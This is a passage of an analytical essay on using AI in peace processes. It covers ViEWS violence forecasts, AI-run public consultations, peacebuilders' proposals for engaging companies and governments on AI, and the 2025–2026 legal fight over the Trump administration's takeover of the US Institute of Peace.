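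A forecasting model can score well on average and still be useless. Most countries at peace this month will be at peace next month, and most wars will still be going on, so a forecaster who always predicts "no change" will usually be right but will never warn anyone. A fair test compares the model with that simple guess and separately scores its forecasts for places where fighting starts after a long period of quiet.

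Mathen and Sharma report what ViEWS forecast in 2025 for two countries where people were already fighting:

| Forecast made in | For | Deaths in Syria | Deaths in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | September 2025 | 194 | 252 |
| June 2025 | September 2025 | 194 | 465 |
| June 2025 | February 2028 | 452 | 117 |

The forecast for Ukraine nearly doubled in a month, which Mathen and Sharma attribute to new data showing greater risk. They acknowledge that the figures may seem low for ongoing wars. They conclude that ViEWS can accurately predict where violence will occur but has trouble predicting how much.

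These numbers don't support the first half of that conclusion. Fighting in Ukraine in September 2025 was predictable without a model. The figures include no new outbreak, so they can't show whether ViEWS would warn a diplomat about a country that is still at peace.

Mediators would value that kind of warning most. According to Dialogue Action, analysts are good at listing what makes a conflict likely but much worse at predicting when it will start, and AI might help with the timing. In Peace Policy, Lisa Schirch, who served on an international panel on AI and peacebuilding, calls current uses of AI in early warning "promising – albeit nascent".

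Governments may ignore a good forecast. Dialogue Action says that existing warning systems are often quite accurate, and that specialists on Sudan gave stark warnings before the war there, but governments did nothing. More accurate forecasts alone won't fix that. Hegre (2025), in *How artificial intelligence can support peace*, proposes using AI for scenarios as well as forecasts. Scenarios might give officials more to act on by letting them compare what may follow from different choices.

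### What peacebuilders had tried by 2026

Large online consultations, which Ashby's article did not propose, are the best-documented use of AI in peace processes. In 2020 the UN's envoy for Yemen used a commercial tool, Remesh, to consult hundreds of Yemenis about a ceasefire and the political process. Participants gave their views anonymously. Tools of this kind group similar answers, let participants vote on each other's, and show mediators where people agree. The UN then consulted more than 1,000 Libyans in a similar way, and the Finnish peace foundation CMI held online dialogues in Sudan in 2023 and Yemen in 2024 and 2025.

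These consultations show that the method works in countries at war, but not that it changed what the parties signed. They can also miss the people who suffered most. Wählisch and Kufus note that by the end of 2020 about two-thirds of Colombians in urban areas had steady internet access, compared with less than a quarter in rural areas. They recommend studying internet access before any dialogue and combining online and in-person meetings.

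The largest review of the field is *Artificial Intelligence and Peacebuilding* (2025), by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body in Switzerland. It draws on more than 600 items, but these include policy reports as well as peer-reviewed articles and case studies, according to IPIE's press release for the review, *The Double-Edged Sword of AI in Peacebuilding* (2025). The total is therefore a poor guide to how many tools anyone has tested.

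| Study | Method | Used in the field | Proposed or tested elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPIE | Review of more than 600 documents | Early warning, online dialogue, crisis mapping, efforts to reduce online hostility | Wider use of small language models that reflect local contexts |
| Dialogue Action | Roundtables, with no trial of its own | Other groups' consultations in Libya and among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders | Both ceasefire ideas, an archive for mediators, simulated opponents for negotiators to practise on |
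| Wählisch and Kufus | Earlier research and the authors' own experience | Consultations in Yemen, Libya and Sudan | Their framework for choosing a tool to suit each conflict |
| Mathen and Sharma | Synthesis of other people's work | ViEWS forecasts, UN consultations | AI that checks negotiators for bias; a Google DeepMind tool tested only outside conflict zones |

Slachmuijlder reads IPIE's review as proof that the tools work and that institutions have been slow to adopt them. She blames the slow adoption on poor infrastructure, tools designed in English, and pilot projects that end when donor funding runs out. Jankin and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that adoption was still "largely experimental" and that the field lacked a strong empirical foundation. Their view is more convincing, because evidence that the tools have been used doesn't show that they are accurate. IPIE itself asks for open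 data on failures as well as successes.

The studies are also less independent than they look. Wählisch helped run the UN consultations that he and Kufus assess. He is also a main author of the Swedish study and took part in a panel discussion that informed Mathen and Sharma's paper.

The strongest resistance to AI concerns the negotiations themselves. Dialogue Action says the hours that enemies spend explaining themselves to each other are part of making peace, because they build a relationship. Software that summarised both positions in a minute would remove that benefit. Speed can also push leaders into a deal that their followers won't accept. A mediator sometimes has to withhold information or tell only part of the truth, which people may tolerate from a person but not from a machine.

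The DeepMind experiment used a program called the Habermas Machine to write statements that a group could agree on. Mathen and Sharma report that 56% of participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, but the participants were not at war with each other, so the experiment doesn't answer the objections above. Wählisch and Kufus are enthusiastic about using AI to analyse what people say, but they argue that nobody can automate the slow building of trust. Ashby likewise told Waging Nonviolence that technology could hardly replace contact between people.

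Each side may also distrust the other's software, or refuse to tell any program what it would settle for. Dialogue Action suggests that the parties could ask several models the same question and examine the answers together, or design a joint forecasting tool whose data both could inspect. Either exercise might help even if the software were mediocre, because the two sides would have to work together.

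## What did they ask of peacebuilders, companies and governments, and what came of it?

Ashby wanted peacebuilders to approach AI companies while the technology was still new. She told Waging Nonviolence that people in her field had not foreseen what social media would become and were now "playing catch up". If they talked to AI developers early, they could study together how a product might contribute to a conflict before the product was widely used. Mohajer asked Washington for money, and the Alliance for Peacebuilding, a network of more than 200 organisations, asked governments for regulation. After the Trump administration fired most of USIP's board and staff in March 2025, the institute could do little to press for any of this.

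### An early start with the companies

Ashby noticed that companies and peacebuilders use the word "accountability" differently. To a peacebuilder, it can mean holding someone responsible for war crimes or mass atrocities. She didn't say what companies mean by it, but it is presumably something milder, such as publishing test results or answering to a regulator. The two sides could agree that a company must be accountable and still disagree about what it had promised, so she wanted them to settle on common terms.

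Her plan gave companies little reason to act on what peacebuilders told them. She said that social media companies pay most attention to the United States and Europe, where they face the most scrutiny, and care less about harm in Myanmar, Ethiopia or Sri Lanka. An AI company with the same priorities could listen to peacebuilders from those countries without changing anything.

Ashby wanted peacebuilders to build datasets in neglected languages, which would have given them something to offer companies. Companies could use the data to improve their models and content moderation, so offering it might get peacebuilders a meeting. But apart from privacy, Ashby set no conditions on what companies could do with the data.

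In the interview, Ashby put more faith in courts. She described two lawsuits against Facebook in Kenya, where the company had a content moderation centre. Activists had brought one over an Ethiopian who died after Facebook ignored a warning that people were targeting him online. Kenyan moderators had brought the other over the trauma of their work. Companies dislike following different rules in every country, so she thought stronger courts in many places would push them towards binding international rules. Lawsuits can compel companies to act in a way that meetings can't, but they usually come after the harm that early engagement is supposed to prevent.

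As its own contribution, USIP said in December 2023 that it was "forming" an AI Working Group of peacebuilders from around the world to study what AI meant for peace and security and to produce guides, studies and tools. It invited technology companies, researchers and charities to join. The announcement gave no members, budget or start date. When Waging Nonviolence asked Ashby a month later what her article had left out, she talked about courts and about mapping where people get their news, and did not mention the group. It is unclear whether the group ever met or published anything.

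Other institutions have since held meetings of the kind Ashby wanted. At the 2025 Stockholm Forum, the University of Birmingham's Centre for AI in Government and Sweden's Folke Bernadotte Academy brought diplomats and technologists together to discuss AI in peace processes, according to the university's *A new kind of peacemaker*.

### Building tools instead of asking for them

Julie Hawke, who leads peacebuilding and research at Build Up, thinks peacebuilders should define the tools themselves. Writing for the Kroc Institute in February 2026, she reversed the usual advice to keep "humans in the loop", where people check a machine's work at key stages. She would rather put AI in the loop of a peace process that people already run. Peacebuilders would start from a need, such as checking whether the parties are keeping a ceasefire, then decide whether software would help.

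She gave an example of how to do it badly. A developer could train a hate-speech detector on artificial posts, write the labelling rules without consulting the community, and have language models check the results, so that nobody targeted by the hate speech takes part.

In Sudan, local practitioners working with Build Up discussed what counted as hate speech while they trained a detector on posts from the current war. Build Up's partners in Kenya did the same for "polarizing" posts. They were sceptical at first but came to regard the tool as their own.

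Hawke was describing her employer's projects and gave no accuracy figures. Local people are more likely than a distant company to know which words are currently used as insults. But in a civil war, the people who label the posts may themselves support a side, so a mission would need to know who they were and where they disagreed.

Her approach can't replace Ashby's, because a Sudanese hate-speech detector doesn't affect what a commercial chatbot tells Sudanese voters, and only the chatbot's company can fix that.

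### A seat at the table, and what to ask for there

Ashby also wanted peacebuilders to take part when governments discussed AI, because peacebuilders know the communities where it might cause harm. At the United Nations, the secretary-general's new advisory body was preparing for a summit in September 2024. The European Union was finishing its AI Act, and she hoped its limits on facial recognition would spread to other regions. She also wanted peacebuilders to be heard in countries rich enough to develop the most advanced models, including those in North America and the Gulf. She said much less about what rules they should propose.

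The Alliance for Peacebuilding had published a fuller list two months before her article. In *Designing AI for Conflict Prevention & Peacebuilding*, Zuroski, Corrado and Hume (2023) complained that governments were writing AI policy without considering conflict. The 2022 AI plan of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, did not mention peacebuilding at all. Their first recommendation was for governments to adopt AI standards that prevent violence. Among other things, they wanted:

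- legal liability for companies whose generative AI tools contribute to violence or atrocities
- watermarks or hidden code that identify AI-generated content
- a ban on training facial recognition and image or voice generators on personal information from the internet
- a minimum amount of monitoring by companies in countries with many users and a severe risk of disinformation
- a regulator whose leadership includes officials who work on preventing conflict and atrocities

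The monitoring rule addresses the neglect that Ashby described, since it would require companies to spend money in places they might otherwise ignore. But a strict version of the training ban might outlaw the facial recognition software that one group in Ukraine was using to look for war criminals.

The Alliance's second recommendation, a tool to detect divisive posts and help people "translate" them into language that promotes peace, is less convincing. Zuroski and colleagues based it partly on research showing that certain ways of talking about peace increase support for peacebuilding, which is not evidence that they reduce violence. One of their sample messages makes the political argument that American military interventions since 2001 have worsened sectarian tensions and caused widespread violence. People who disagreed would see the tool as biased, and people with a real grievance might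 resent software that softened their words.

### Would more money have helped?

Mohajer wanted the United States to spend some of the Pentagon's AI money on peace. In the opinion piece republished by SMT Center, she wrote that the Pentagon had allocated $1.8 billion to AI in its 2024 budget, while AI for peace had no funding. She did not say how much should move or who should receive it. Even 3% would have been $54 million, almost as much as USIP's budget for 2023.

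She wanted research on less widely spoken languages and on ways to reach people who cannot read or lack internet access, so that thousands of citizens could answer open questions about their constitution or security forces in their own dialects. She also wanted software to detect whether people felt positively or negatively about a proposal, language models to write conflict analyses in minutes, and autonomous machines to monitor ceasefires. She predicted that machine learning could speed up agreement on how to govern a country "within weeks".

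The work on languages is the best part of this list, because companies have little commercial reason to pay for it. Sorting answers faster doesn't build trust between armed groups, so the prediction about weeks is the worst part.

The source of the money could also be a problem. Mohajer presented the software that measures people's feelings partly as a way to help the US government learn what people in conflict zones think. If the Pentagon paid for such a survey, people there might reasonably take it for intelligence gathering and refuse to answer, or give answers they thought were safe.

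She was right that peace got little attention in public spending on AI. In May 2023, the Biden administration announced $140 million for AI research through the National Science Foundation. The examples of public benefit that Zuroski and colleagues listed from it were climate, agriculture, education and cybersecurity.

Military spending on AI has grown a great deal since she wrote. According to the law and national security site Just Security, the Pentagon's AI budget for the 2026 fiscal year was over $13 billion, although that figure may not cover the same things as Mohajer's $1.8 billion. No one at the Pentagon appeared to be responsible for directing AI investment towards protecting civilians. The National Priorities Project's *$54 Billion for Killer Robots* (2026) describes a $54 billion request for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare programme. The group, which campaigns against military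 spending, expected that year's defence bill to include only about $1 billion of the request. Even $1 billion would be about 18 times what Congress gave USIP in 2023.

Whether money is the main obstacle depends on the task. More money would pay for Ashby's map of where people get their news and would keep pilot projects going after their first grants. It would do much less for early warning, where Hawke agrees with Dialogue Action that the weak point is governments' will to act. Hawke also says dialogue depends on people feeling heard, which more money would not achieve.

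Hawke wants practitioners to have training and resources, so she isn't arguing against funding. Before buying another forecasting system, a sensible funder would pay for language data and for field trials that measure errors. Mohajer's article calls for research and development but not for such trials.

### The takeover of USIP

On 19 February 2025, President Trump ordered USIP to cut its work and staff to the minimum the law required. On 14 March he fired all the board members whom presidents had appointed, leaving only the three officials who hold seats through their government posts. They replaced the institute's president and transferred its headquarters to the agency that manages federal property. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, entered the building to install the new leadership. On 28 March the administration fired more than 200 employees,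 most of the remaining staff.

Five of the fired board members sued, arguing that Trump had ignored the limits that USIP's founding law sets on removing them. They said that if their removal was illegal, so was everything the new leaders had done. Judge Beryl Howell agreed on 19 May. She reinstated the five and reversed the firing of the staff and the transfer of the building.

The government argued that the Constitution gives the president control of executive power, and that USIP exercised that power. Howell had compared the institute's work to gathering and sharing information. In June 2025, three judges of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended her ruling while the government appealed. In their order, *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson* (2025), they said the government would probably win because brokering peace abroad is part of foreign policy.

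The judges took their examples from statements that the institute's side had submitted. USIP had brought Israelis and Palestinians together to plan for Gaza's recovery, and the Philippine government had asked it to help discreetly with a ceasefire. These examples made the institute's peacebuilding look important, which made it easier to argue that the president must control it.

In November 2025, the D.C. Circuit refused to lift part of the suspension. In December, the State Department announced that the institute was now the "Donald J. Trump Institute of Peace", and workers attached the president's name to the building.

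The Supreme Court then strengthened the government's case. In late June 2026, it ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. The fired board members can still argue that USIP is not that kind of agency, but the 2025 order had already treated the institute's work as exercising substantial executive power.

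The appeals court has kept at least one limit on firing since then. In *Abramowitz v. Lake* (2026), Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote for the court that officials could not fire the director of Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster, without the approval of a separate board. Board members whom the president appoints directly can draw only limited support from that case, because it concerned the head of a broadcaster inside an agency.

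The fired board members won a smaller victory on 30 September 2026, when the appeals court temporarily barred the administration from carving Trump's name into the building's facade. Raw Story's *Judges twisted the knife on 'terrified' Trump's legacy obsession* (2026) reports that a divided panel issued the one-sentence order. The board members' lawyers had argued that carving the stone would do irreparable harm, and the Justice Department had replied that it had "no current plans" to do so. The order leaves the existing letters in place and lasts until the court decides the appeal.

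The court had scheduled arguments in the appeal for November. Birle (2026) reports in *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* that on 17 November a panel considered the removal of members of two government boards, one of them probably USIP's. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

It is unclear whether the takeover ended USIP's work on AI. Ashby, who had done most of it, had already left. The institute kept publishing for a time, releasing an analysis of elections in the southern Philippines in June 2025 and an explainer on the peace deal between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo on 3 July, six days after the appeals court suspended Howell's ruling. Neither was about AI, but two articles are too few to show whether USIP had dropped the subject. The firings did remove most of the people who could have put Ashby's proposals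 into practice with local partners.
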